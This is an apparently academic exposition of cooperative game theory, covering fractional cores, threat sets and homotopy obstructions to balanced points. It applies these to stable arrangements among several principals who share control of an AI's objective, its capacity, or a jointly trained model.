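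The fractional core contains no other vector. An unblocked vector gives every coalition at least its worth, and a coalition that can secure the vector gets exactly its worth. The total payoff therefore equals the weighted worth of the supporting collection, and no other balanced collection has a higher weighted worth. The three pairs have a weighted worth of −41, which is higher than the best partition's −42.

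Danilov stated this existence theorem in 1999 and interpreted the weights as shares of time. Here the pairs lose 11, 14 and 16 at half level. Bludov and Musin compare this to an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which can exist even when there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

The result is still not an agreement among all three players, because together they lose 100 and so cannot sign a contract that limits their loss to 41. The vector describes three two-player contracts, and no two can run at the same time, because any two pairs share a player. Taking turns does not help if losses accrue over time, since player 3 loses at the solo rate while players 1 and 2 work together. At every moment the players are split into separate groups, and the smallest total loss from any split is 42. They can reach 41 only if a player can save idle time without loss and use it later.

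Several partial agreements make more sense when they concern different matters. *An equilibrium model with mixed federal structures* (Weber, Makarov and Savvateev, 2014) studies regions that form countries. Each country adopts a policy that minimizes the total distance to its regions' ideal policies, and its regions share the cost equally. Sometimes, however the regions are divided into countries, some group of them has a reason to secede. The paper therefore lets a region belong to several unions, for defence or the environment, say, with participation weights that sum to 1. A group threatens to secede if it can give each member more than that member gets in the worst of the member's current unions. By Danilov's theorem, some system of unions is free of such threats, although each union still has its own policy and the regions have no common one.

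If all the weights are 0 or 1, the supporting coalitions form a partition, and the vector is in the core provided that N can secure whatever its separate groups can. But fractional weights don't prove that the core is empty. In an example from Biró and Fleiner's *Fractional Solutions for NTU-Games*, players C and D can play bridge with A and B or poker with E. C prefers poker and D prefers bridge. Either game is stable, because one of the two would refuse to switch. Playing bridge two thirds of the time and poker one third is also in the fractional core, since C does not want more bridge and D does not want more poker.

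### How a threat enters the model

Game theorists have usually accounted for hostile outsiders when defining V(S), the set of payoffs a coalition S can secure. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) traces the most pessimistic approach to Aumann's 1959 work, in which a coalition assumes that outsiders will try to minimize its payoff. In milder versions, it assumes that outsiders all stay single or all join together. Assuming hostility makes V(S) smaller, so S can block fewer outcomes. The game is still an ordinary NTU game, and its fractional core is nonempty.

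Bludov and Musin give each coalition S smaller than N a separate *threat set* T(S), which restricts only the payoffs of players outside S. The set is closed, comprehensive and possibly empty. It cannot be the whole space, and it is bounded above when restricted to vectors that give every outsider at least their solo payoff. S *threatens* a payoff vector x if x lies in the interior of T(S). The core then consists of the vectors in V(N) that no coalition blocks or threatens.

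Since T(S) is comprehensive, a threat rules out low payoffs for its targets, which may seem backwards. Bludov and Musin have in mind an abandoned player who can inflict a total loss of one unit on the others. Their coalition is then worthwhile only if it earns them at least one unit.

The definition of the fractional core changes in the same way. A coalition S *supports* a vector x if x lies in V(S) or in T(S). The vector x is in the fractional core if no coalition blocks or threatens it and every coalition in some balanced collection supports it.

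### One threat that empties the fractional core

Consider a three-player game in which every coalition, including the grand coalition N, has a total of 0 to divide. Without threats, the core contains only (0, 0, 0). Now let player 3 threaten players 1 and 2 whenever they receive less than 1 between them. Bludov and Musin also let the other coalitions make threats, but only when the targets' total is below −1, and payoff vectors with such totals are already blocked.

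A vector that no coalition blocks or threatens must satisfy

x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

The three players have only 0 to divide, so the core is empty. To be in the fractional core, a vector also needs a balanced collection that supports it. If x₁ + x₂ = 1, player 3 alone can support the vector through the threat, but this uses only player 3's time. Players 1 and 2 must spend their time in coalitions that can secure the vector by production.

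Pair 12 cannot give its members what they need, because it has 0 to divide and they need at least 1 in total. The grand coalition cannot either. Player 1 can therefore work only alone or with player 3, and both require x₁ = 0. The same reasoning gives x₂ = 0. Then x₁ + x₂ = 0, which contradicts the minimum of 1, so the fractional core is empty too.

If N has K to divide instead of 0, the core is nonempty exactly when K is at least 1. For example, when K = 1, the core contains (1/2, 1/2, 0).

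### Why the covering argument fails

The table shows Shapley's covering for the game with K = 0. The corners are far enough out that moving them farther would not change the labels on the boundary. A point's labels are now the coalitions that, by production or by threat, support the last vector reached.

| Point of the triangle | Last vector reached | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corner 1: (−9, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 9) | 1 |
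| Midpoint of side 12: (−4.5, −4.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 5) | 3 |
| Corner 2: (0, −9, 0) | (9, 0, 9) | 2 |
| Midpoint of side 23: (0, −4.5, −4.5) | (4.5, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 23 |
| Corner 3: (0, 0, −9) | (9, 9, 0) | 3 |
| Midpoint of side 31: (−4.5, 0, −4.5) | (0, 4.5, 0) | 1, 3, 13 |
| Centre: (−3, −3, −3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 |

The KKMS theorem allows only the labels 1, 2 and 12 on side 12. The midpoint of that side would have all three without player 3's threat, but it has the label 3 instead, because the threat still applies after players 1 and 2 have passed their solo payoffs. The region with label 3 stretches from corner 3 to the opposite side and separates region 1 from region 2. No point has labels that cover both player 1 and player 2.

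The *degree* of a covering measures the change on the boundary. As a point moves once around the triangle, the centre of its label traces a path, moving in a straight line from one centre to the next where the label changes. The degree is the number of times this path goes around the centre of the triangle, counting turns in the opposite direction as negative. In an ordinary game the degree is 1. Here the path runs from corner 1 through corner 3 to corner 2, then returns along the same two sides, so the degree is 0.

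A covering with nonzero degree has a balanced point inside the triangle. If it had none, we could gradually shrink the loop around the triangle to a point, and the path of label centres would change continuously without crossing the centre of the triangle. The number of turns the path makes around the centre would therefore stay the same. But the path makes no turns once the loop has shrunk to a point, so the degree would have to be zero.

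Musin (2015), in *Homotopy invariants of covers and KKM type lemmas*, introduced invariants of this kind as obstructions to extending a covering from a boundary to the interior. *Balanced sets and homotopy invariants of covers* proves that, for labels with centres, the degree is the only obstruction in this setting. If the degree is zero, the covering always extends to the interior without creating a balanced point.

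When the degree is zero, a balanced point is not guaranteed but may still exist. For example, raising K from 0 to 1 makes the core nonempty, but the degree remains 0 because the label N appears only in the interior and the labels on the boundary do not change.

### When more players can make threats

Adding another threat can restore the fractional core. Suppose player 2 can also threaten players 1 and 3 whenever they receive less than 1 between them, and K is again 0. The path of label centres now turns once in the reverse direction, so the degree is −1. The fractional core contains only (0, 1, 1). Player 1 can secure it alone, and players 2 and 3 each support it through their threats.

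If all three players can make such threats, the labels around the triangle run 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. The path makes two reverse turns and the degree is −2. Bludov and Musin prove that this happens in a whole class of three-player games where each player can threaten anything the other two can produce and is safe from their threats. In this game the fractional core has four vectors:

(1/2, 1/2, 1/2), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

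None of these vectors is feasible, because every coalition has a total of 0 to divide. In an ordinary game, each supporting coalition can at least secure its own members' payoffs. Here, a coalition may support a vector merely because the vector is just high enough to escape the coalition's threat. A nonempty fractional core is therefore a much weaker result in games with threats.

### The generalized theorem

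Bludov and Musin include threats in their framework of firms. In this framework, a balanced set of firms can use exactly the available resources, and each firm has a closed, comprehensive set of feasible payoff vectors. An ordinary coalition is a firm that uses an equal amount of each member's time, and in a game with threats its feasible set is the union of V(S) and T(S). One firm, the *grand firm*, uses all the resources and takes the place of N.

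**Generalized theorem.** If a game is balanced and homotopically nontrivial, its core is nonempty.

*Balanced* means, as before, that the grand firm can secure every vector common to all the firms of a balanced set. *Homotopically nontrivial* means that the labels on some loop, or on some sphere when there are more players, wind around the target and cannot be unwound without crossing it. A nonzero degree is the simplest case. Bludov and Musin also construct a game with four firms and five payoffs that has a more complicated kind of winding, which the degree does not measure.

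Their example of two hikers shows why balance is not enough. The only payoff is the height they reach. Climbing alone, one friend can reach height 0 and the other 1,000, and each solo climb is a firm that uses one friend's time. Only these two firms together use up all the time, and both can reach only heights up to 0. The game is therefore balanced if the friends can reach height 0 together, but its core is empty because the stronger climber blocks everything below 1,000. The theorem does not apply because with a single payoff there is no loop to go around.

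For games with threats, the balance condition is too strong to be useful. If T(S) contains a vector that gives every outsider at least the solo payoff, it also contains every vector that gives outsiders exactly their solo payoffs and members of S any amount. S supports all these vectors through its threat, and each outsider can secure their own payoff alone. Since S and the single-outsider coalitions partition N, balance would require N to be able to give members of S unlimited payoffs while everyone gets at least the solo payoff. The boundedness assumption rules this out.

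In a balanced game, a threat can rule out only payoff vectors that give some outsider less than they could get alone, and that outsider already blocks those vectors. Threats therefore leave the core unchanged, and Scarf's original theorem shows that it is nonempty.

The proof still works if we weaken the condition by testing only vectors that no coalition blocks or threatens. The game with player 3's single threat satisfies this weaker condition vacuously at K = 0, because no such vector has the support of a balanced collection. But the game's core is empty, so the condition on winding is still necessary.

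### Counting a threat as the targets' own demand

Bludov and Musin also define an *effective game*, an ordinary NTU game in which S can secure whatever lies in V(S) or in the threat set of the players outside S. For example, a threat by player 3 against players 1 and 2 becomes an option of pair 12. The effective game rules out exactly the same vectors as the game with threats, so the two games have the same core.

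Scarf's theorem applies directly to the effective game. With player 3's single threat, pair 12 has an effective worth of 1 and the other smaller coalitions have 0, so the game is balanced exactly when K is at least 1. When all three players make threats, every pair has an effective worth of 1, which gives the division game, and balance requires K to be at least 3/2. The effective game is therefore a simpler test than the degree when the only question is whether the core is nonempty.

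The degree matters for the fractional core because the fractional core depends on whose time a threat uses. In the effective game with player 3's single threat, coalitions 12 and 3 support (1/2, 1/2, 0) even when K = 0. But in the original game, the threat uses player 3's time, and players 1 and 2 have nowhere to spend theirs.

### Symmetric threats

Bludov and Musin prove that the fractional core is nonempty under two conditions. One, *strong dominance symmetry*, requires that for every division of the players into two groups, either each group can strictly threaten everything the other can produce, or each can produce strictly more than the level at which the other's threats apply.

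The other condition is a strict form of ordinal convexity for the effective game. It applies to any two coalitions that together leave out at least one player, where neither coalition contains the other. Any payoff vector that both coalitions can secure must lie in the interior of the feasible set of their union or their intersection. With three players, this only requires that any two players can both do strictly better as a pair than alone.

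The game with player 3's single threat violates the symmetry condition, because player 3 can threaten everything pair 12 can produce but the pair has no effective threat in return. Suppose the pair can now threaten player 3 whenever player 3 receives less than 1. The vectors (a, 1 − a, 1), with a between 0 and 1, are then in the fractional core, since coalitions 12 and 3 support them through their threats. The convexity condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in this game because pair 13 has less to divide than player 3 now requires alone, yet the fractional core is nonempty.

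The proof starts from the effective game, whose covering has degree 1. The centres of a coalition and of its complement lie on opposite sides of the centre of the simplex. Wherever threats dominate, returning to the original game exchanges the labels of the coalition and its complement. The convexity condition ensures that the labels at each boundary point are nested, so the exchanges fit together into a continuous map of the sphere. By symmetry, this map sends opposite points to opposite points. Every such map has odd degree, a fact closely related to the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, so the degree cannot be zero.

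### Parties in a parliament

The framework of firms also covers a model of a parliament. Each party holds seats or, more generally, amounts of several kinds of power, and a *working coalition* is a set of parties whose power adds up exactly to the total. A party blocks a policy if it has a feasible policy that is higher in every dimension. The parliament as a whole can adopt any policy that is feasible for all the parties of some working coalition. Balance requires that no further policies become feasible for the parliament when parties' power can be counted in fractions. If there are more kinds of power than policy dimensions, the generalized theorem gives no guarantee, and Bludov and Musin prove that arbitrarily small changes to the total power and the feasible policies can make the fractional core empty.

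## An AI whose objective any majority can reset

Suppose three people or organisations, called principals, jointly control an AI, and any two of them can set its objective. An objective lasts only if no two principals would both gain by replacing it. The lasting objectives therefore form a core, and balancedness can help show whether any exist.

### Published work on shared control

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, has often treated disagreement among those people as a voting problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) also considers that a group badly served by an AI might pool its resources and build its own, and refers to cooperative game theory for analyzing such cases. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that as the number of principals grows, the set of preferences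 they share shrinks rapidly, so alignment has to be a negotiation among them.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use a core to look for an AI-written statement that a divided population can accept. A coalition blocks a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible alternatives, and small coalitions need a larger share than big ones. The paper proves that some statement is always unblocked, using a procedure in which voters take turns striking out what they like least. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this core to the question of which options society should consent to, including what an AI may do. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) studies elected committees, where a coalition can object with its proportional share of the seats, and describes whether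 a stable committee always exists as a major open problem.

In other papers, the AI systems are the players. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds that core stability follows immediately only in a degenerate case where agents produce no more together than separately. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) sorts language-model agents into teams and cites a survey that calls cooperative game theory underexplored in this field.

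None of these papers appears to use balancedness. The closest work is by Song and colleagues, whose data exchanges are balanced games, but their players decide whom to share data with, not what an AI should pursue. The calculations below are therefore original except where credited to a source.

### Three objectives in a cycle

Suppose the principals can choose among objectives A, B and C, with the payoffs below. If no two principals agree, the AI stays idle and everyone gets 0.

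| Objective | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Who replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 3, with C |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 3, with A |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2, with B |

A pair can secure whatever any of the three objectives gives its members, so V(12) contains everything below (2, 0) or (1, 2) in the first two coordinates. Objective C adds nothing, because B is better for both. Similarly, pair 13 can secure (2, 1) with A or (0, 2) with C, and pair 23 can secure (2, 0) with B or (1, 2) with C. A principal alone can secure only 0. All three together can choose A, B or C, so V(N) contains everything below (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) or (0, 1, 2).

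Each replacement in the table raises both members' payoffs by 1, so every objective has a pair that blocks it. A pair that blocks one of the three payoff vectors also blocks any vector below it, so the core is empty.

Balancedness fails at (1, 1, 1). Pair 12 can secure this vector with B, pair 13 with A and pair 23 with C, and the three pairs are balanced with weights of one half. The grand coalition N cannot secure it, because every objective leaves one principal with nothing. If principals 2 and 3 swap names, this is the first version of the pairing game, in which three players could only split into a pair and a single player. Here all three principals can stay together, with the AI nominally serving all of them, but its objective still ignores one.

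The example also creates a problem for a proposed test of AI systems. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats a deployed AI as a voting rule that turns a request and the stakeholders' stated preferences into an output. Under its majority criterion, the AI should not return an output if a majority strictly prefers another possible one. No AI can meet this criterion when the possible outputs are A, B and C. The paper's unanimity criterion, which rejects an output only if everyone prefers another, rules out none of the three. Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system violates a criterion instead of requiring full compliance. In a case like this one, the count would measure disagreement among stakeholders as well as the quality of the AI.

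*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) draws people's rankings of a language model's possible responses from a family of random models. With at least three people, the probability of such a cycle among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability that one response beats every other by majority goes to zero, and for three people it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

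Principals choosing from a short list are much less likely to end up in a cycle. With three principals, three objectives and all strict rankings equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. But the list of objectives an AI could pursue is rarely short, and a principal who is losing has a reason to propose a new one that splits the current majority.

### Who may mix objectives

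Now suppose the AI can pursue a mixture, either by dividing its time among the objectives or by choosing one at random. Payoffs are then averages. Giving each objective a third of the time yields the payoff vector (1, 1, 1), which was missing from V(N).

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) recommend this mixture for the same cycle, with three people ranking three colours. They criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training language models on people's comparisons of responses. This method in effect gives each option points for its place in every ranking. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the three options tie at 3 points each, and chance variation in training can tip the model towards one of them. A *maximal lottery* instead assigns probabilities so that, on average, its draws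 win at least as many votes as they lose against draws from any other lottery. Here each option gets a probability of one third.

Whether the equal mixture is stable depends on who else is allowed to mix.

**Only all three principals together may mix.** The pairs' feasible sets do not change. A partition into a pair and a single principal meets the balancedness condition, because N can choose the pair's objective and the third principal gets at least 0. For the collection of all three pairs, checking every combination of one option from each pair shows that any vector all three pairs can secure lies below A, B, C or (1, 1, 1). N can secure all four, so the game is balanced.

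The equal mixture is also in the core. A pair could block it only by giving both members more than 1, but every objective gives at least one member of each pair 1 or less. N cannot give everyone more than 1 either, because the payoffs in every mixture total 3.

**Pairs may mix too.** Each pair can now give both its members 4/3.

| Pair | Mixture | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A for 1/3 of the time, B for 2/3 | (4/3, 4/3, 1/3) |
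| 13 | A for 2/3, C for 1/3 | (4/3, 1/3, 4/3) |
| 23 | B for 1/3, C for 2/3 | (1/3, 4/3, 4/3) |

All three pairs can secure (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), which has a total of 4. N has only 3, so the game is not balanced.

This alone does not prove that the core is empty, because balancedness is sufficient but not necessary for a nonempty core. Suppose first that every principal gets less than 2. Pair 12's mixtures of A and B lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, so the pair blocks any payoff vector that does not satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4. The corresponding conditions for the other pairs are x₁ + 2x₃ ≥ 4 and 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4. Adding the three inequalities gives 3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 12, so the total must be at least 4, which is impossible. A principal can get 2 only if the AI spends all its time on that principal's favourite objective, and a pair would replace that objective as before. The core is therefore empty.

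The principals could restore stability if they gained enough by acting together. If the AI achieved a third more with the support of all three, N could secure (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), and no pair could improve on it.

A rule that lets pairs choose an objective but not a mixture is hard to enforce. Principals 1 and 2 could set A for four months and then B for eight, and repeat this every year. They would choose a single objective at each reset, but over the year they would have their mixture. The rule must therefore also limit how often a pair can reset the AI.

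The equal mixture is a maximal lottery, but this also doesn't protect it from a majority that can reset the probabilities. If we draw one objective from the equal mixture and one from pair 12's mixture, the chance that the pair's draw is better exceeds the chance that it is worse by 2/9 for each of principals 1 and 2. For principal 3, the chance that it is worse is greater by 4/9. These differences cancel, so the average vote is a tie, as a maximal lottery requires. But principals 1 and 2 both want the change, and as a majority they can make it.

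### Quotas and the number of objectives

If there are only two objectives and no principal is indifferent between them, at least two of the three principals prefer the same one, so it is stable. A cycle needs at least three objectives. In general, the number of alternatives needed for a cycle depends on how much the winning coalitions overlap. The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) restates Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem that the core is nonempty for all possible preferences exactly when there are fewer alternatives than this number.

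If any q of n principals can reset the AI's objective, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up (Freixas and Kurz, 2017, *Bounds for the Nakamura number*). For two of three it is 3. For seven of ten it is 4, because each coalition of seven leaves out three principals, so it takes four coalitions to leave out each of the ten at least once. Ten principals with a quota of seven can therefore always settle on one of three objectives, but with four objectives their choices may cycle. If the quota is half the principals or fewer, two groups with no members in common can each reset the objective, so the Nakamura number is 2 and the AI could switch between two objectives forever.

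Letting every winning coalition mix objectives does not lower this limit. Mixtures of k objectives form a space with k − 1 dimensions, and a 1979 result by Joseph Greenberg guarantees a stable point there if the quota is more than (k − 1)/k of the principals, which is the same condition as Nakamura's. With a quota of two out of three principals, the condition holds for mixtures of two objectives but not of three.

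Even when a stable policy exists, the principals may not be able to reach it in one step. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) considers majority voting on policies that vary in several dimensions. With an odd number of voters, a core policy generally beats every other policy, so some majority can move straight to it from any other policy. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello showed in 2024 that this can fail with an even number of voters. Under some regularity assumptions, if the only core policy lies in the interior of the policy space, there is another policy from which no majority would move directly to it.

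### Dividing the AI's time

The principals might divide the AI's time, each using their share as they like, instead of choosing among fixed objectives. Suppose any coalition of at least q principals, but not all n, can command 1 unit of AI time, all n together can command K units, and smaller coalitions get nothing. With q = 2 and n = 3, this is the division game, whose threshold is K = 3/2.

To find the general threshold, seat the principals in a circle and take every group of q neighbours. There are n such groups, and each principal belongs to q of them, so the groups are balanced with weights of 1/q. Their weighted worth is n/q, and balance therefore requires

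K ≥ n/q.

The condition K ≥ n/q is also sufficient, because an equal division then gives any group of q principals qK/n, which is at least 1, and larger groups get more. If a reset takes seven of ten principals, K must be at least 10/7, or about 1.43.

The principals don't have to value time equally, because rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect balance and K compares amounts of time rather than satisfaction.

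If a majority can take over the whole AI without losing anything, K is 1, and no quota short of unanimity passes the test. Raising the quota still helps, because full cooperation then has to add less. For ten principals, it must add 67% with a quota of six, 43% with seven and 11% with nine.

### Unanimity and vetoes

The principals can also change who is allowed to act. The table compares three rules for three principals who have K = 1.2 to divide.

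| Who can act | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| Any two | None |
| Principal 1 and at least one other | Principals 2 and 3 get at most 0.2 each |
| Only all three | Every division of 1.2 |

Under unanimity, coalitions smaller than N can't guarantee their members anything, so N can match whatever they promise. In the cyclic example, A, B and C all become stable. But whichever objective comes first can stay. If the AI starts with A, principal 2 gets nothing, and principal 1 can refuse every change. With ten principals, one can block a change that the other nine want. The core is also no guide to dividing the AI's time, since it includes divisions that leave someone with nothing.

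If one principal has a veto, the game is balanced, however many objectives there are and whether or not coalitions can mix them. Suppose principal 1 has the veto and every coalition in a balanced collection can secure x. The balancing weights of each principal's coalitions sum to 1, so if principal j is missing from a coalition that contains principal 1, j must belong to another that doesn't. That coalition is powerless, so xⱼ is at most 0. Everyone with a positive payoff in x must therefore belong to every coalition in the collection that contains principal 1. If one of these coalitions can act, N can copy its choice, which gives those principals at least their payoffs in x and everyone else at least 0. If none can act, no payoff in x is above 0. Either way, N can secure x. Freixas and Kurz state the corresponding fact about voting by assigning an infinite Nakamura number to a rule with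 a vetoer.

This stability disadvantages the other principals. In the cyclic example without mixing, if principal 1 has the veto, the only stable objective is A, which is principal 1's favourite and gives principal 2 nothing. When time is divisible and K = 1, principal 1 gets all of it. If principal 2 had any time, principals 1 and 3 could take it and split it between them.

Principals 2 and 3 are in this position because either can replace the other. A different rule, the *Shapley value*, gives each player their average contribution over all orders of joining. It would give principal 1 two thirds of the AI's time and the others a sixth each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has a three-agent example with the same figures, and notes that the Shapley value gives a share to agents who are not needed, while a scheme based on bargaining power gives substitutes nothing. A charter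 that gives one principal a veto for the sake of stability therefore needs separate protection for the others, such as a guaranteed minimum of AI time.

Chooi and colleagues use the *proportional veto core*, introduced by Hervé Moulin in 1981, which gives coalitions veto power in proportion to their size. A coalition T blocks an objective if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − |T|/n of the listed objectives to it. Two of three principals can therefore block an objective only if they both prefer more than a third of the list to it. In the cyclic example, no pair agrees on more than one better objective, which is exactly a third of the list, so A, B and C are all stable.

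Scarf's theorem shows that any finite list of objectives contains one that is stable under this rule. Suppose every coalition T in a balanced collection, with weights λ(T), can secure x.

1. Call an objective bad for T if it gives some member of T less than x does. T can secure x only if less than a fraction |T|/n of the objectives are bad for it.
2. An objective that gives principal i too little is bad for every coalition containing i, and those coalitions' weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the fractions bad for each coalition is therefore at least the fraction of objectives that are bad for anybody.
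3. That weighted sum is less than Σ λ(T)|T|/n, which equals 1 because each of the n principals contributes 1/n to it.
4. Some objective is therefore bad for nobody. N can choose it and secure x, so the game is balanced.

Under this rule a majority can no longer choose the objective outright, because two of three principals can rule out only one objective from a list of three. The result also depends on the list, since adding many similar objectives changes how much a coalition can rule out. Chooi and colleagues use this dependence deliberately. If a language model produces neutral statements 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority, any minority larger than 1% can block the insults. Chooi and colleagues add that the distribution of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

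Dong and colleagues found that the original proportional veto core can work badly when voters also state which options they find acceptable. In one example, almost all voters approve almost all options, yet no one approves the only option that survives. In their version, a coalition can block an option only if every member disapproves of it. Since this removes some blocks and adds none, at least one option still survives.

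### Partners who train a model together

The same threshold applies when partners decide whether to train an AI together. Suppose three partners each own a third of a pool of chips, and training a useful model takes two thirds of the pool. Any two partners can train a model without the third, so the model that all three train must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as the one that two can train.

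If a pair's model is worth 100 million dollars and the joint model 140 million, some pair receives at most about 93 million under any division and would do better on its own. If the joint model is worth 150 million, only an equal division is stable.

Adding the third partner's chips also increases computing power by half. The partnership is therefore stable only if value grows at least in proportion to computing power over this range. If returns diminish, all three partners can do better by training together than if a pair trained alone and left the third with nothing, but they have no stable way to divide the gain.

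The computing power needed to train a useful model affects which partners can leave. If it takes more than two thirds of the pool, no pair can train one without the third partner, and every division is stable. If a third is enough, each partner can train alone, and a division can be stable only if the joint model is worth at least three times as much as a single partner's. Reducing the computing power needed therefore makes the partnership harder to hold together, unless the value of the joint model also rises.

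Unequal holdings can give one partner a veto even if the agreement doesn't. Suppose partner 1 owns half the chips and the others own a quarter each. Partners 2 and 3 then have too few chips to train without partner 1, but either can train with partner 1. There are now stable ways to divide a joint value of 140 million, and in all of them partners 2 and 3 get at most 40 million each and partner 1 gets at least 60 million.

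A fixed sharing rule can also cause instability. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) simulates participants who form groups to train models together, and looks for arrangements in which no participant gains by moving alone to another group, a different requirement from the core's. When groups divided their surplus equally, no such arrangement existed in three of five simulations. When payments depended on how much each pair of participants gained from working together, the process settled in all five, at the highest estimated total value.

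### When the core is empty

The partnership can survive an empty core. In the cyclic example without mixing, the principals may keep the AI and keep renegotiating its objective, from A to C to B and back to A. If each objective lasts equally long, every principal gets an average of 1, the same as from the equal mixture. They lose only what the resets waste, including any work the AI abandons half finished.

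Principals who look ahead may never start the cycle. When the objective is A, principal 3 gets 1 and can raise this to 2 by joining principal 2 in a switch to C. But principals 1 and 2 would then both gain by switching to B, which gives principal 3 nothing. The core depends only on the first gain, so it can overstate how readily a cautious principal would join a new majority.

Switching costs have a similar effect, and we can calculate how large they must be. Without mixing, each reset gives both members of the pair an extra 1, so a loss of 1 per member makes every objective stable. If pairs can mix and the equal mixture is in force, a pair can raise both members' payoffs by at most 1/3 each, so a loss of 1/3 per member is enough to make that mixture stable. When the AI's time is divisible and K = 1, stability requires a reset to destroy at least a fraction 1 − q/n of what the quota would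 gain control of. This fraction is a third when the quota is two of three principals and 30% when it is seven of ten.

The *least core* also gives the figure of one third. It is the set of divisions that minimise the largest amount by which any coalition falls short of what it could get alone. With K = 1, the three principals achieve this by dividing the time equally, which leaves each pair 1/3 short. The least core still provides a division when the core is empty, and it shows how much friction would be needed for an agreement to hold. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses it to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content.

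A binding charter can take options away from a coalition. It might forbid pairs to mix, impose a waiting period between resets or require unanimity for certain changes. Reducing what smaller coalitions can secure never removes a vector from the core, so these rules can only help stability. But they work only if the same majority cannot repeal them. If any two principals can amend the charter and then reset the AI, their feasible set is as large as before, apart from the delay. The amendment clause therefore matters as much as the clause on objectives. Physical control of the AI matters as much too, since two principals who hold a copy may be able to ignore the charter.

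If principals can leave and build their own AI system, instability may end in separation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* compares this to a dinner party splitting up to go to different restaurants, which can be better than forcing a minority to go somewhere they dislike. Unlike the restaurants, the separate AI systems may have to deal with one another, and they may come into conflict if their goals differ. That risk would make leaving less attractive to principals who foresee it.

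## An AI whose capacity is divided into shares

Majority control is unstable because two of three principals can take over the whole AI. Suppose instead that the AI's capacity is divided equally among n principals, so that each directs one unit. Coalitions can pool their members' units to run projects, such as medical research or translation. A project may benefit everyone, including principals outside the coalition that runs it.

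A plan lists the capacity spent on each project. A coalition S can carry out any plan that uses at most |S| units, where |S| is the number of its members. V(S) contains the payoffs that these plans give the members, and everything below them, assuming that all shares outside S stay idle. Changing that assumption can make an empty core nonempty, or the reverse.

### Adding up the coalitions' plans

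Suppose there are three projects and three principals, each with one unit of capacity. Project 12 gives principals 1 and 2 a payoff of 1 each per unit of capacity, and projects 13 and 23 do the same for the other pairs. A pair that spends both its units on its own project gets 2 for each member, so every pair can secure (2, 2, 2) for its members. Adding half of each pair's plan puts one unit into each project, which uses all three available units. Each principal then gets 1 from each of two projects, so the grand coalition N can also secure (2, 2, 2).

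The same addition works in general. Suppose every coalition S in a balanced collection, with weights λ(S), can secure the payoff vector y with a plan x(S). The combined plan Σ λ(S) x(S) uses at most Σ λ(S)|S| shares of capacity, which equals n because the weights of the coalitions containing each principal add up to 1.

As in an exchange economy, quasi-concave utility ensures that the part of this plan contributed by coalitions containing principal i gives i at least yᵢ. The other coalitions only add capacity to projects, so if i's utility never falls when more is done, i still gets at least yᵢ. So N can secure y, the game is balanced, and by Scarf's theorem it has a nonempty core.

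*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* contains the closest published result, which is for linear utilities. *Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies* (2017) mentions related results by Chander and Tulkens and by Elliott and Golub. The extension to quasi-concave utilities and the examples with principals are original except where credited to a source.

Dividing the AI into equal shares also meets the threshold from majority control, which required N to command n/q times as much AI time as a group of q principals. N then always has exactly n/q times as much capacity as such a group.

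### Three conditions

The proof requires divisible capacity, a taste for mixtures and no harm from other people's projects.

Without divisible capacity, N may be unable to carry out the combined plan. Suppose each project needs two units to run and gives one member 2 and the other 1, in the same cycle as in the pairing game. Three units are enough for only one project, so this is the version of the pairing game with an empty core. If projects can run at half scale, N can run all three at half scale and give everyone 1.5. This is stable because a pair can give both its members at most 4/3 each.

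A taste for mixtures means convex preferences, as in the exchange economies. Suppose capacity is divisible, but a project with less than two units produces nothing of value. N can then run three projects at half scale, but nobody wants the results, so the core is empty again.

Some indivisible choices may still have a stable outcome. For the committee elections mentioned earlier, *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) shows that a stable committee exists for up to eight voters.

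The argument still holds if there is a limit on how much capacity a project can use. We can let plans exceed the limit and treat the excess as wasted, which preserves both the preference for mixtures and the absence of harm.

### Finding a stable plan

When utilities are linear, there is a simpler way to find a core outcome than Scarf's algorithm. Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that a core outcome exists when a group divides a fixed budget among public goods. His proof uses personal prices at which all participants, spending their own shares of the budget, would buy the same plan. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) recounts that this plan maximizes the product of everyone's utilities, provided that no project has a funding cap.

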